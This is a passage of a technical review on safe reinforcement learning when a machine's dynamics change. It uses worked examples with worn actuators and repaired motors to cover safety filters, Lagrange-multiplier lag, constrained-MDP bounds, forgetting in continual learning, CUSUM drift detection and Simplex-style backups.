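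| Task | RCPO alone | With penalty and filter, 10 candidates | With penalty and filter, 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.34 |
| Point robot, buttons | 1.69 | 1.98 | 1.58 |
| Point robot, pushing | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Point robot, circle | 2.47 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Car, goal | 2.23 | 1.84 | 2.65 |
| Car, buttons | 1.89 | 1.92 | 1.52 |
| Car, pushing | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
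| Car, circle | 1.58 | 1.44 | 1.49 |

Violations were less frequent than under RCPO in seven of eight tasks with 50 candidates, in four with 10, and in only two with 20. Most differences are small compared with the variation between the three training runs. Kwon and colleagues find that the number of candidates has no consistent effect, which they attribute to large prediction errors that lead the filter to misjudge commands. Picking the highest-scoring commands can add to these misjudgements, since it favours commands whose danger the model underestimates.

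The target of δ = 0.02 is also lenient for these tasks. RCPO alone keeps violations below 2 per cent in five of the eight, so a filter could meet the guarantee there without reducing violations at all. The largest reduction was with another base algorithm, PPO-Lagrangian, on the point robot's circle task, where violations fell from 13.4 per cent to between 2.0 and 4.3 per cent. But the training penalty alone reduced them to 2.2 per cent, so little of the improvement came from the filter.

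Kwon and colleagues trained with parameters from 0.3 to 1.7, then tested outside that range, from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, with more obstacles. They report that the combined method balanced high return with few violations well in all tasks. CPO and Saute, two algorithms that enforce their limits strictly, also had few violations but had much lower returns. The other algorithms' results varied widely, even though they received the true hidden parameters as inputs. These tests are the better evidence for the method, but they were run in simulation, and Kwon and colleagues warn of false confidence when the recorded episodes cover extreme dynamics poorly.

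### What breaks a filter

In the actuator example, a wrong limit on drift matters quickly. Suppose b starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.02 per step instead of the assumed 0.01. From the sixth step on, the true value is below the filter's range. After ten steps b is 0.30, but the lower end of the range is 0.35. At a tilt of 1, the filter may then approve a push of 0.86. That would be enough if b were 0.35, but with b at 0.30 the tilt can rise to 1.04.

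An abrupt change can make the machine break its safety limit in one step. On the worn machine at a tilt of 1, the filter permits a push from 0.67 to 3.82, so it accepts the learned gain of 2.4. If b has just jumped to 1, the same push sends the tilt to between −1.3 and −1.1. The next measurement reveals the new strength only after the machine has broken its limit. At the update rates of Neural Barriers, the filter issues about ten commands before it revises its margin and about 50 before it installs a new network.

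Limits on the motor command shorten the time that every certificate lasts. If the command must stay between −1 and 1, the filter can return the machine from a tilt of 1 only while b is at least 0.3. The range that lasted 32 steps now lasts 15, even if the actuator never weakens. A barrier condition gives protection only if an available command can satisfy it. Ohnishi and colleagues have to assume that a safe command exists to obtain their strongest results, as do Kwon and colleagues.

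Both the safety check and the learning are weaker when sensors measure part of the system's state badly or not at all. If each tilt reading can be wrong by 0.05, a command of 1 from the upright position determines b to within 0.21 instead of 0.1, and the renewed certificate lasts 15 steps instead of 27. A variable with no sensor, such as the swing of a load under a crane, is harder to allow for. The filter has to consider every value that fits the readings, or count the variable's effect as part of the disturbance. In the actuator example, raising the bound on the disturbance from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the permitted ratio of largest to smallest b from 7 to 5. With a bound of 0.8 the permitted ratio is 1.4, and with a bound above 1 no controller can guarantee that the system stays within its limits, even if it knows b exactly.

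## Training under cost limits, and forgetting what was safe

A safety filter needs a model that predicts the effect of each command. Without such a model, an engineer can put the limit into the training objective, so that the policy learns to stay within it. The usual framework is the constrained MDP, which sets a limit d on the expected cost of an episode. Violations become more frequent after the machine changes, because the learner detects the change by exceeding the limit.

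### A price that rises too late

Lagrangian training turns the limit into a price. The learner subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier, and alternates between two updates:

policy: change the parameters to raise (expected reward − λ × expected cost)

multiplier: λ(next) = max{0, λ + η × (measured cost − d)}

The penalty weight rises when the cost exceeds the limit, which makes the policy more cautious, and falls when the cost is under the limit, which lets the policy take more risks. The constant η sets how fast the weight changes.

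Suppose a vehicle's motor turns a command u into a speed b·u. The reward is 10 times the speed minus u²/2 for energy, the cost is the speed, and the limit on the cost is 2. For a given multiplier λ, the best command is b·(10 − λ). With a worn motor (b = 0.5), training settles at a multiplier of 2 and a command of 4, which gives a speed of 2, equal to the limit. Then a technician fits a new motor and b becomes 1. The table shows how training continues with η = 0.2, assuming that after each episode the policy becomes the best one for the current multiplier.

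| Episode | Multiplier | Command | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 after the repair | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 8 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 17 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The repair immediately doubles the vehicle's speed. Training then nearly doubles it again, because the penalty on speed is still close to its old value while the new motor needs less energy to go fast. The vehicle takes until the 17th episode to get within 10 per cent of its limit.

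A policy that learns faster cannot avoid this, because each unit of excess speed raises the multiplier by only 0.2. The multiplier has to rise from 2 to 8, so the net excess over all episodes must be 6/0.2 = 30. Raising η from 0.2 to 1 reduces that total to 6. With η = 2, however, the multiplier overshoots, and the speed alternates between 4 and 0 indefinitely. The average speed is exactly the limit of 2, but every other episode runs at twice the limit.

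In one variant, CPPO-PID, the multiplier includes extra terms for the current excess and its latest increase. These terms damp the swings, so an engineer can use a larger η. They fall to zero once the cost settles at the limit, so any lasting rise in the multiplier must still come entirely from the accumulated excess.

If the motor wears out again, the multiplier is too high, and the vehicle runs at only 0.5 until the multiplier comes down. A fixed multiplier of 8 would keep the speed within the limit before and after every such change, but the worn vehicle would always run at a quarter of its permitted speed.

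### When no algorithm can keep both promises

Theorists studying this problem measure two totals over T episodes. Regret is how much less reward the algorithm earns than the best single policy, chosen in hindsight, that meets the cost limits on average over the run. Violation is the total cost above the limits. Researchers look for algorithms that keep both totals sublinear, meaning they grow more slowly than T, so that each total's average per episode tends to zero.

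*Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024) starts from an impossibility result that Mannor and colleagues proved in 2009. If rewards and constraints can change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, no algorithm can keep both regret and total constraint violation sublinear in the number of episodes.

A small example shows why. In each of 1,000 episodes, a learner drives either fast, for a reward of 1, or slowly, for no reward. Slow driving exactly meets the cost limit. Fast driving exceeds the limit by 1 for the first 500 episodes. Conditions may then improve, so that fast driving stays 1 below the limit for the remaining 500, or they may not. The data from the first half are the same either way. If conditions improve, always driving fast meets the limit on average and earns 1,000, so a learner with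 low regret must have driven fast through nearly all of the first half. If they do not improve, the same learner has built up a violation of about 500 by the halfway point and cannot offset it, because slow driving is never below the limit.

Stradi and colleagues obtain a weaker guarantee, in which regret and violation are both of order

√T + C.

C measures how far conditions depart from a fixed reference, added up over all episodes. It is the larger of two sums, one for the expected rewards and one for the expected costs, each calculated with the reference that makes it smallest. If nothing changes, C is zero. In the worst case it grows as fast as T, so the bound gives no guarantee.

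How long a change lasts therefore matters more than how often changes happen. Suppose the expected cost of one action rises by 0.1 for 50 of 10,000 episodes and then returns to normal. C is 50 × 0.1 = 5, which is small compared with √T = 100. If the same rise starts halfway through the run and is permanent, C is 5,000 × 0.1 = 500. A variation budget, such as the one Iten and colleagues assume, ranks these cases the other way round because it counts each change only once. The temporary rise and its reversal use 0.2 of the budget, while the permanent rise uses 0.1.

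Stradi and colleagues let rewards and costs change but hold the transition probabilities fixed, so the bound does not cover a worn motor. In the vehicle example, the safety rule stayed the same, but the effect of each command changed. Ding and Lavaei (2023) and Wei and colleagues (2023) allow the transition probabilities to change, within a limit on the total variation. Both methods restart the learning at intervals, according to Tomashevskiy's survey. However, Stradi and colleagues point out that both methods let episodes below the cost limit cancel out episodes above it.

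Such cancellation can hide many violations. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints*, give the example of a learner that is 1 above the limit in half of its episodes and 1 below it in the other half. Its net violation is zero, but its positive violation, which counts only the excesses, is half the number of episodes. Violations also cancelled out for the vehicle that alternated between speeds of 4 and 0. Both Zhu and colleagues and Stradi and colleagues bound the positive violation.

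Zhu and colleagues achieve regret and violation of order √T even when the costs change arbitrarily. This does not contradict the impossibility result, because they compare the learner with the best policy that meets the limit in every episode. In the example of fast and slow driving, that policy always drives slowly, so a learner that does the same has no regret. The learner must also see, after each episode, what every action in every state would have cost, but on a real machine it usually sees only the costs of the actions it took. The transition probabilities are again fixed.

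### A hundred bad episodes in a row

As with the misses in adaptive conformal prediction, a bound on the total violation does not restrict when violations happen. If the bound over T episodes is √T and each unsafe episode exceeds the cost limit by 1, a run of 10,000 episodes can contain 100 unsafe ones, all in a row right after a repair.

Optimism makes early violations more likely. The algorithm of Stradi and colleagues treats each cost as possibly lower than its measured average, by a margin that depends on C and shrinks as data accumulate. It can therefore choose any policy that might turn out to be safe, so it does not overlook a good one. A safety filter would instead use the same uncertainty to reject commands. When C is unknown, a second algorithm chooses between several copies of the first, each of which uses a different value of C.

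Stronger protection requires costs that do not drift. In *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025) allow the rewards to change freely but draw the costs from one fixed distribution. If the engineer supplies a policy that stays strictly below the limits, together with its expected costs, their algorithm meets the limits in every episode with high probability. It chooses at random between the safe policy and a more promising one. If the safe policy costs 10, the new one could cost up to 40 and the limit is 25, the algorithm can use the new one with probability one half. The limit applies to the expected cost averaged over this random choice, so an episode that uses the new policy can still have an expected cost of 40. A repair could also change the cost of the supposedly safe policy and invalidate the calculation.

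Later work has mostly improved the rates. In *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) study systems with too many states to list in a table, where the rewards change but the distribution of costs is fixed. Their bounds on regret and violation over T episodes are of order T^(3/4), which is 1,000 when T is 10,000. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) claims the optimal rate of √T for this setting, which would reduce the figure to 100.

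*Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) describes another weakness of the √T + C bound, in problems where each episode is a single decision. C includes changes in the rewards, so the bound on violations can become useless even if the constraints never change. The paper's goal is guarantees that weaken only when the constraints themselves drift. For the same kind of problem, *Bandits in Flux* (2026) bounds both dynamic regret and violation without tuning the algorithm to the amount of change in advance.

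### Robots that lose and regain limbs

Coursey and colleagues tested what happens when the dynamics change and the safety rule stays the same. Their half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, was rewarded for speed but had to stay below about 3.2 metres per second. It started intact, and after every million steps the researchers removed a leg, restored it or switched which one was missing. A four-legged "ant" lost and regained its two front or two back legs under a similar speed limit. In the last benchmark, a robot arm learned to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer, with two million steps for each task, and then repeated all three. A coffee mug stood between the arm and its goal, and the cost was the mug's tilt in degrees.

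The learners knew when each change occurred. The constraints were soft, applying only to the average cost. Each algorithm ran with five random seeds.

The baseline was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps and here ignored costs. PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID add a Lagrange multiplier, which sets how heavily costs count against reward. At each update, CPO (constrained policy optimisation) looks for the best policy that meets the cost limit and stays close to the current policy. It does not carry a multiplier over from before the machine changed, but it still estimates costs from past episodes. The methods with EWC (elastic weight consolidation) in their names limit changes to network weights that mattered in earlier conditions. Normalised forgetting is the reward lost between leaving a condition and returning to it, as a share of the reward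 gained by learning.

| Algorithm | Half-cheetah: total cost | Half-cheetah: normalised forgetting | Arm: total cost | Arm: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7,368 | 0.242 | 112,210 | 89% |
| CPO | 496 | 0.588 | 68,818 | 85% |
| PPO-Lag | 831 | 0.284 | 55,758 | 12% |
| CPPO-PID | 577 | 0.242 | 18,057 | 1% |
| PPO+EWC | 6,423 | 0.242 | 130,253 | 88% |
| Experience replay | 667 | 0.173 | Ran out of memory | – |
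| CF-EWC | 6,294 | 0.221 | 126,259 | 79% |
| Safe EWC | 393 | 0.180 | 25,014 | 14% |

Safe EWC, one of the two methods that Coursey and colleagues propose, had the lowest cost on the half-cheetah and forgot little. It trains on the reward minus 5 times the cost, so its penalty weight is fixed and cannot lag. Its advantage over CPO is uncertain, because its costs had a standard deviation of 452 across seeds and tasks. With the front leg missing, its average cost was 359, compared with 39 for CPO.

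The results on the arm tasks show the drawback of a fixed penalty on cost. Safe EWC closed the tap in 3 per cent of cases, pushed the button in 39 per cent and never closed the drawer, so its cost was low partly because the arm seldom finished the task. CPPO-PID had an even lower cost and almost never succeeded. CPO solved most tasks, but its cost was nearly three times that of Safe EWC.

Violations rose at the start of each new task, although the rule about speed or the mug had not changed. CPO's cost jumped both times the arm switched from the tap to the button, while Safe EWC's did not. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgets its safety constraint when the task changes.

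Forgetting is only one possible explanation. At the first switch, the arm had never tried to reach the button, so it could not have forgotten how to do so safely. The second jump is better evidence of forgetting, but CPO reached the button in every case and Safe EWC in fewer than half, so Safe EWC's arm had fewer chances to hit the mug. For the running robots, a restored leg could raise the speed at once, as the new motor did for the vehicle. Running a saved copy of the old policy on the restored robot would separate the two explanations. If the copy kept to the speed limit, later training must have erased something useful.

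### Does a safety limit make a learner forget?

Coursey and colleagues report a fundamental tension between satisfying constraints and remembering earlier conditions. Their main evidence is that CPO forgot more than twice as much as PPO on the half-cheetah. But CPO is built on a different algorithm, TRPO, and the study did not run TRPO without constraints. CPO's network also had 128 neurons instead of PPO's 32, and its learning rate was more than three times as high. Any of these differences could have caused the extra forgetting.

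CPPO-PID and PPO-Lag allow a fairer comparison because both are built on PPO. On the half-cheetah, CPPO-PID had the same normalised forgetting as PPO, 0.242, with less than a tenth of the cost. PPO-Lag forgot slightly more, at 0.284. On the ant, PPO-Lag scored 0.001 and CPPO-PID 0.013, both below PPO's 0.022. The ant figures are low partly because most algorithms were still improving late in the sequence, which can hide forgetting. Even so, these results do not support the idea that safer algorithms generally forget more.

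There is stronger evidence for a conflict between safety and task performance. In the running tasks, a faster robot earns more reward and is more likely to break the limit. In the arm task, the learners with the lowest costs also had the lowest success rates.

### Protecting old weights

A neural network forgets because training for a new condition changes weights that the old condition needs. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty for such changes:

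loss = loss on the current task + sum over all weights of (κ/2) × F × (weight − old weight)².

F estimates how much each weight mattered. It is the average squared derivative, with respect to that weight, of the logarithm of the probability of the recorded actions, so it is large when a small change in the weight would strongly affect what the policy does. The constant κ sets the strength of the protection. Weights with a small F can still change to fit the new task.

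If the policy has only one parameter, this amounts to a compromise. The balancing machine's best gain is 2.4 with a worn actuator and 1.2 with a new one. Suppose that after the repair, training minimizes the average squared tilt, under disturbances of variance 1, plus a penalty of (k − 2.4)² that protects the old gain. The gain k then settles at about 1.66, and the average squared tilt on the repaired machine is 1.27, compared with a minimum of 1.00. Making the penalty ten times as strong moves the gain to 1.96 and the average to 2.39. A larger network can avoid this compromise only if it handles the two conditions with different weights and its inputs show which condition the machine is in.

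In the half-cheetah runs, consolidation alone did not reduce average forgetting. PPO scored 0.242 with and without it. Forgetting fell to 0.180 only when Coursey and colleagues also subtracted the cost from the reward. They have no run with the cost penalty but without consolidation, so the improvement may have come entirely from the penalty. Adding the cost to the training loss instead gave exactly the same figures as consolidation alone (PPO+EWC). They suggest that the penalty was too weak, but a recorded cost does not depend on the network's weights, so adding it to the loss does not change the gradient.

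CF-EWC, their other proposal, reduces the protection of weights in proportion to the cost of the actions they produced. This lets the network forget unsafe behaviour but does not teach it safe behaviour, and CF-EWC still had a cost of 6,294 on the half-cheetah.

Coursey and colleagues calculate the importance estimates, F, from the last episode of each task, when the policy is at its best. A policy that has learned to avoid danger produces few records of recovering from it, so the weights that control recovery may get little protection.

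Consolidation also makes learning harder over time, because each finished task adds another penalty. Networks can lose the ability to learn even without such penalties, a problem known as loss of plasticity. One cause is that some units come to output zero for every input, so they receive no gradient and further training cannot revive them. Loss of plasticity is also a safety problem for a machine that keeps changing, because a network that learns more slowly after each change takes longer to stop breaking the limit.

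### Keeping old conditions and discarding stale data

Replay preserves what a policy has learned by training it on old data alongside new data. Coursey and colleagues kept the last five million transitions and drew half of each training batch from them. On the half-cheetah, this gave the least forgetting, but the final reward was 505, compared with 2,079 for PPO. The policy had learned little that it could forget, and its cost was low mostly because it ran slowly. PPO is designed to learn from data collected by its current policy, so replay might work better with an off-policy algorithm.

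Replay conflicts with the resets and sliding windows that keep a model current. Old records are needed if the earlier dynamics will return, as when a half-cheetah loses the use of a leg only temporarily. After a permanent change they can do harm, as in the experiments of Yang and colleagues.

An operator can avoid the conflict by labelling records with the condition of the machine. If a maintenance log shows which actuator was installed, the controller can store a gain of 2.4 for the worn one and 1.2 for the new one, and switch between them on the day of the repair. But conditions seldom recur exactly. The next worn actuator may have a strength of 0.6, and neither stored gain is best for that. A policy that takes the strength b as an input and applies a gain of 1.2/b covers every case, provided that b can be determined.

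### Inferring the condition from recent behaviour

Context-inferring methods estimate such hidden quantities from the machine's recent responses. They can train on records from every past condition to learn how conditions vary, then use only current data to identify the present one.

*Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method of this kind called CASRL. It predicts the next state with a fixed model, trained in advance under normal conditions, and adds a correction that a neural network computes from all transitions so far in the current episode. At each step, a planner simulates many action sequences several times each and ranks each sequence by its average result in its worst simulations. Each predicted violation carries a penalty at least as large as the most reward an episode could offer. This penalty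 is fixed, so there is no delay while it adjusts after a change, as there is with a Lagrange multiplier.

At the start of an episode, the network has no transitions to use as input. CASRL therefore also requires each plan to be safe according to the fixed model alone. In the tests, this condition reduced violations considerably, with little loss of reward. It protects best when the machine's dynamics are close to those of the fixed model. On a simulated cart that had to swing up a pole, violations were concentrated where the masses and the pole's length differed most from the fixed model's values.

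The other test used a simulated robot arm that brought medicine to a patient's mouth and had to avoid touching the patient, who moved differently in each episode. In both tests, CASRL had fewer violations and higher returns than a method that adjusts the weights of its network during operation. Chen and colleagues also always included the rare unsafe records in each batch among the examples the network had to predict. Predictions became more accurate in unsafe states and no worse elsewhere, which is a reason to keep unsafe records longer than ordinary ones.

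CASRL assumes that the engineer knows which states are safe and, like Adaptive Shielding, that conditions change only between episodes. Tomashevskiy's survey describes later methods that relax other parts of the approach. Khattar and colleagues (2024), for example, use earlier tasks to choose the starting policy and learning rate for the next one, to shorten training after a change.

Even a correct inference can come too late to prevent a violation. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that violations may occur whenever the environment changes faster than the learner can adapt. The vehicle with the multiplier needed 17 episodes to get close to its limit, so it would never settle if the environment changed every ten episodes.

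Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, turns this comparison into a rule. His method, LILAC+, forecasts how conditions will change and calculates

ratio = speed of the forecast change / speed at which the learner can adapt.

If the forecast is a change of 0.6 over ten steps, or 0.06 per step, and the learner can adapt to 0.04 per step, the ratio of the two rates is 1.5. A ratio above 1 makes the method more cautious before the change arrives. If 20 units of permitted cost remain for 100 steps, each step could use 0.2. In one setting of the formula, a ratio of 1.5 reduces this to 0.13.

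In a simulated motorway merge, LILAC+ had fewer violations than learners with fixed constraints or none, and its reward remained competitive. But it read the traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and the sensor noise directly from the simulator, so the test did not show whether it could infer them. LILAC+ forecasts conditions by counting how often one followed another in the past. This may work for rush hours, but it cannot predict a fault or repair that has never happened before.

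## Detecting drift, pausing learning and falling back

When the dynamics change without warning, the operator has to detect the change from measurements and respond before the machine breaks a limit. The protection depends on both how quickly the alarm comes and how well the controller that takes over performs.

### Signals worth monitoring

| Signal | What a shift suggests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
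| Errors of a fixed dynamics model | The machine responds differently | Faults in parts that the policy does not use; errors that cancel out |
| Mix of loads, set points and weather | The operating statistics have changed | Wear, damage and repairs |
| Distance to each safety limit | The machine has less room for error | Changes that feedback hides until the room runs out |
| Share of commands that the safety filter replaces | The policy and the filter's model disagree more often | Changes that the filter's own model does not include |

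Prediction errors are the most direct evidence that the dynamics have changed, but only if the model stays fixed. An algorithm that retrains its model every day can keep the errors small while the machine wears out, because each new model fits the machine's latest condition, so the operator needs an old model for comparison.

Averaging the errors can also hide a change. Suppose a repair raises the strength of the balancing machine's worn actuator from b = 0.5 to b = 1, but the model still assumes 0.5. Each prediction is then wrong by 0.5 times the command. At the learned gain of 2.4, the command keeps changing sign, so the average error stays near zero while the swings grow. Multiplying each error by its command before averaging reveals the change.

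Monitoring only the tilt does not reveal actuator wear, because feedback masks its effect. At the original gain, the machine stays stable even after its actuator has lost half its strength. A safety filter can be just as uninformative. If its model still describes the worn actuator after the repair, the filter passes the learned gain's commands and records no interventions.

### The CUSUM test

One large prediction error may come from a chance disturbance, but a long run of small errors in the same direction seldom does. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up such evidence. After each measurement y it computes

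S(next) = max{0, S + ln[p1(y)/p0(y)]},

where p0(y) is the probability of the measurement if nothing has changed and p1(y) is its probability after the change. The test raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. Before the change, the logarithm is negative on average, so S keeps returning to zero. Afterwards S climbs, and its average rise per measurement is the information per sample.

For independent measurements, the mean time between false alarms is at least e^h samples. Choosing h as the logarithm of the desired time gives the approximation

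delay ≈ ln(mean time between false alarms) / information per sample.

If normally distributed errors shift by δ standard deviations, the information per sample is δ²/2. To allow at most one false alarm in 10,000 samples, the threshold can be set at ln(10,000) ≈ 9.21. A shift of half a standard deviation then takes about 9.21/0.125 = 74 samples to detect, and a shift of a tenth takes about 1,840. A shift one fifth as large takes 25 times as long. This threshold gives fewer false alarms than one in 10,000, so an engineer who tunes it by simulation to give exactly that rate can reduce the delays to about 50 and 600 samples.

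Raising the required interval between false alarms from 10,000 samples to a million lengthens the detection delay by only half. A motor controller that takes 100 measurements a second needs the longer interval, since 10,000 samples would mean a false alarm every 100 seconds. A cooling plant with a measurement every five minutes takes about five weeks to collect 10,000 samples. With the 10,000-sample interval, the cautious delays for the plant are six hours for the larger shift and more than six days for the smaller one. The real delays are longer, because successive measurements in a building resemble each other and so carry less information than independent ones.

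Wear takes even longer to detect because the shift grows from zero. Suppose the average error grows by 0.0001 standard deviations per sample. In a test tuned for a shift of half a standard deviation, S begins to climb steadily only when the average error reaches 0.25 standard deviations, after 2,500 samples, and the alarm comes roughly 600 samples later. A test tuned for a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation would raise the alarm after about 1,900 samples in total. The slow drift for which safety tests built for a fixed system gave wrong results is therefore also hard to detect with an alarm.

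For the balancing machine, the information per step is half the product of the squared change in b and the squared command. If b falls from 1 to 0.95 at a gain of 1.2, detection takes about 5,100 steps. The average squared tilt rises by only 0.4 per cent during that time, so the delay hardly affects performance. But a certificate that assumed b was within 0.02 of its original value would be wrong for the whole delay.

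The repair has the opposite problem. At a gain of 2.4 the commands are large, and a test tuned for exactly this change reaches its threshold after about four steps. By then, the typical tilt has grown from 1 to about 3.4, past the earlier limit of 3.

Monitoring a cause can give much earlier warning than monitoring its effect. In the crane example, heavy loads rose from 2 to 30 per cent of runs. With the same false-alarm setting, a test that counts heavy loads takes about 16 runs to detect the change, while a test that counts violations takes about 490, during which the crane breaks its limit seven or eight times.

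### From wider margins to shutdown

An alarm means that the data no longer fit the old model, but the operator may not know what changed. The mildest response is to widen the safety margins. On the worn machine, a filter could allow for any b from 0.5 to 1 instead of 0.45 to 0.55. At a tilt of 1, it would then reject the learned push of 2.4, which is too strong if b is 1. This works only if the wider range includes the changed machine's value of b.

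The operator can also freeze the policy, which keeps the learner from training on misleading data, such as readings from a failed sensor. Freezing does not help after the repair, because a gain frozen at 2.4 is still unstable.

An operator who discards old data can use the CUSUM test to choose the cutoff, because the last time S was zero estimates when the change happened. Archiving the old records is safer than deleting them, since the alarm may be false or the old conditions may return. With few records left in use, the model's uncertainty is large, and the operator usually needs a more cautious controller until new data arrive.

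Returning to the baseline restores the original gain of 1.2, which is stable for any b between about 0.17 and 1.83. That range covers both the worn actuator and the new one, but the performance that the learner had gained is lost.

Shutdown is the last resort, and some machines can't safely be switched off. A cooling plant can usually stay off for a while, but the balancing machine tips over when its motor stops, and a drone falls. Engineers have to define another safe way to end operation for such machines, such as a controlled landing for the drone. A fast change also leaves no time to try the milder responses first, so after the repair the balancing machine would have to go straight to its baseline.

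### A backup that suits the changed machine

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, builds this return to a baseline into the control system. A complex controller runs the machine in normal conditions, and a decision module switches to a simple, verified backup while the backup can still recover the machine. Engineers have to verify only the backup and the switching rule, so the complex controller can be a learned policy that changes every day.

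Both depend on the dynamics. Commands are limited to between −1 and 1, so a weaker actuator can counteract less tilt. With disturbances of up to 0.1, the largest tilt that a new actuator can counteract is 4.5, compared with 2.0 for one at half strength.

The decision module has to switch earlier, because the learner may make one more bad move. On the new machine, the worst command turns a tilt of x into 1.2x + 1.1, so the learner may stay in control up to a tilt of about 2.8. On the worn machine, the limit is about 1.2. A switching rule designed for the new machine would therefore leave the learner in control at tilts from which the worn machine cannot recover. The arrangement then fails even if the backup's gain is stable at b = 0.5.

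To prevent rapid switching between the two controllers, the module should wait for a much smaller tilt, or for a minimum time under the backup, before the learner resumes.

### Event-triggered restarts on quadcopters

Holzapfel and colleagues combined a backup with change detection in Event-Triggered SafeOpt (ETSO). The algorithm tunes a controller's gains by safe Bayesian optimisation and compares the performance of each flight with the model's prediction. It declares a change when

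|measured − predicted performance| > √ρ × (standard deviation) + noise allowance,

where ρ and the noise allowance grow slowly with the time since the last restart. The theoretical threshold became so large in later rounds that it could miss changes, so the researchers multiplied its first term by 3/4 and its second by 1/4.

After an alarm, ETSO flies one round with the backup gains. It discards all earlier data except the flight that set off the alarm, calculates a new safety threshold from the backup's performance, and starts exploring again.

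The tests used a small Crazyflie quadcopter and its simulator, with four adjustable gains and the manufacturer's settings as the backup. In one simulated test, the researchers multiplied the gains of the inner attitude controller by 0.65, which has the same effect as a wrong value for the quadcopter's moment of inertia. Ordinary SafeOpt, which kept exploring using its old safe set, crashed in all 50 runs. ETSO never crashed, and neither did a version of SafeOpt that had stopped exploring before the change, so continued exploration caused much of the danger.

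On the real quadcopter, with a factor of 0.40, both versions of SafeOpt crashed in two of ten runs, while ETSO did not crash in any. Ten runs without a crash are compatible with a crash rate of up to about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Changing only the shape of a flat flight path barely affected performance, and ETSO did not restart, so it did not have to relearn the same gains.

Li and colleagues object that the trigger may not respond reliably during changes, which would put safety at risk. This is plausible because the trigger checks each flight separately, so a small, lasting error may never cross the threshold, whereas a CUSUM test would add the errors up. New data also pull the model's predictions towards the changed performance. In the quadcopter tests, every change came after ETSO had finished exploring, when the trigger was most sensitive. The threshold is larger during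 exploration, when the algorithm deliberately tries uncertain gains.

The safety proof assumes that ETSO detects every relevant change, that the gains in use at that moment do not cause immediate failure, and that the backup is safe in every condition the quadcopter might enter. It also assumes a minimum time between changes, which excludes continuous wear.

### Pausing updates on a schedule

An operator can also freeze the policy routinely instead of waiting for an alarm. *Pausing Policy Learning in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2024) argues that regular pauses can increase reward when conditions change. The learner forecasts the value function for the start of the next cycle, updates its policy towards that forecast for part of the current cycle, and then holds the policy fixed.

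One upper bound on dynamic regret has three parts. The first grows when there is less time for updates, because the policy is left further from its target. The second comes from forecasting errors and does not depend on how the cycle is divided between updating and pausing. The third adds up how far conditions have moved since the current phase of updating or pausing began, and a pause can reduce it. If conditions change by v per episode, ten episodes of continuous updating contribute 0 + 1 + … + 9, or 45 times v. Five episodes of updates followed by a pause of five contribute 10v each, or 20v in total. If conditions do not change, the third part is zero and it is best not to pause.

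Pausing lowers the upper bound on regret because the bound restarts its count when the pause begins, even though conditions keep changing. Lowering this bound does not prove that the actual regret is lower, so the case for pausing rests on the experiments. Lee and colleagues tested simulated swimming and running robots whose rewards changed over the episodes. Their method earned more reward than soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, in most cases, but it also used forecasts, which soft actor-critic lacked. Better evidence for pausing comes from comparing versions of their own method, where updating all the time did not always give the highest reward.

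These experiments test changing rewards rather than changing dynamics, such as a worn motor, and the regret bound does not limit safety violations. Pausing learning has a separate safety advantage, because an engineer can test the frozen policy and then run exactly the policy that passed. A policy that updates every few minutes may have changed by the time the test report is finished.

### Detecting workloads in a live system

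Computer services must also keep running while an algorithm learns on them, and they offer far more data on changing conditions than most machines. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2022) combines a safety monitor, a default policy and a detector of changed conditions. In its main case study, a simulated service sent each request to one of several servers, and a learner chose how long to wait before sending a duplicate to another server. Short waits reduce delays for slow requests, but the duplicates can overload the servers.

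The monitor took over when any queue exceeded 50 requests. It stopped all duplication and returned control only when every queue was below 3 requests. The wide gap between the two thresholds prevented rapid switching. Without the monitor, delays could grow indefinitely during training.

The detector grouped conditions by the rate and size of incoming requests, which the engineers knew mattered, rather than by changes in the transition probabilities. The system trained a separate policy for each group and explored only the first time a group appeared. Performance remained good even when the detector assigned the wrong group 10 per cent of the time.

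A general-purpose change detector did much worse on request traces from a real web company. With its default settings, it created hundreds of models. After tuning, it still failed to sort the conditions correctly when traffic changed smoothly. It also could not follow abrupt changes in quick succession, because it needs each condition to last for a minimum time. On the smooth trace, the full framework improved the slowest response times by 22 per cent on average compared with a single continually trained policy.

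The result supports monitoring known causes of change, as in the crane example. The safeguard is harder to transfer to a machine, because a queue of 50 requests drains once duplication stops, but a machine may have no default action that reverses the damage. A second case study, on video streaming, used a precaution that suits physical systems better. The learner at first controlled only decisions where mistakes could do no harm, and gradually took over riskier ones.

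### Learning in working cooling plants

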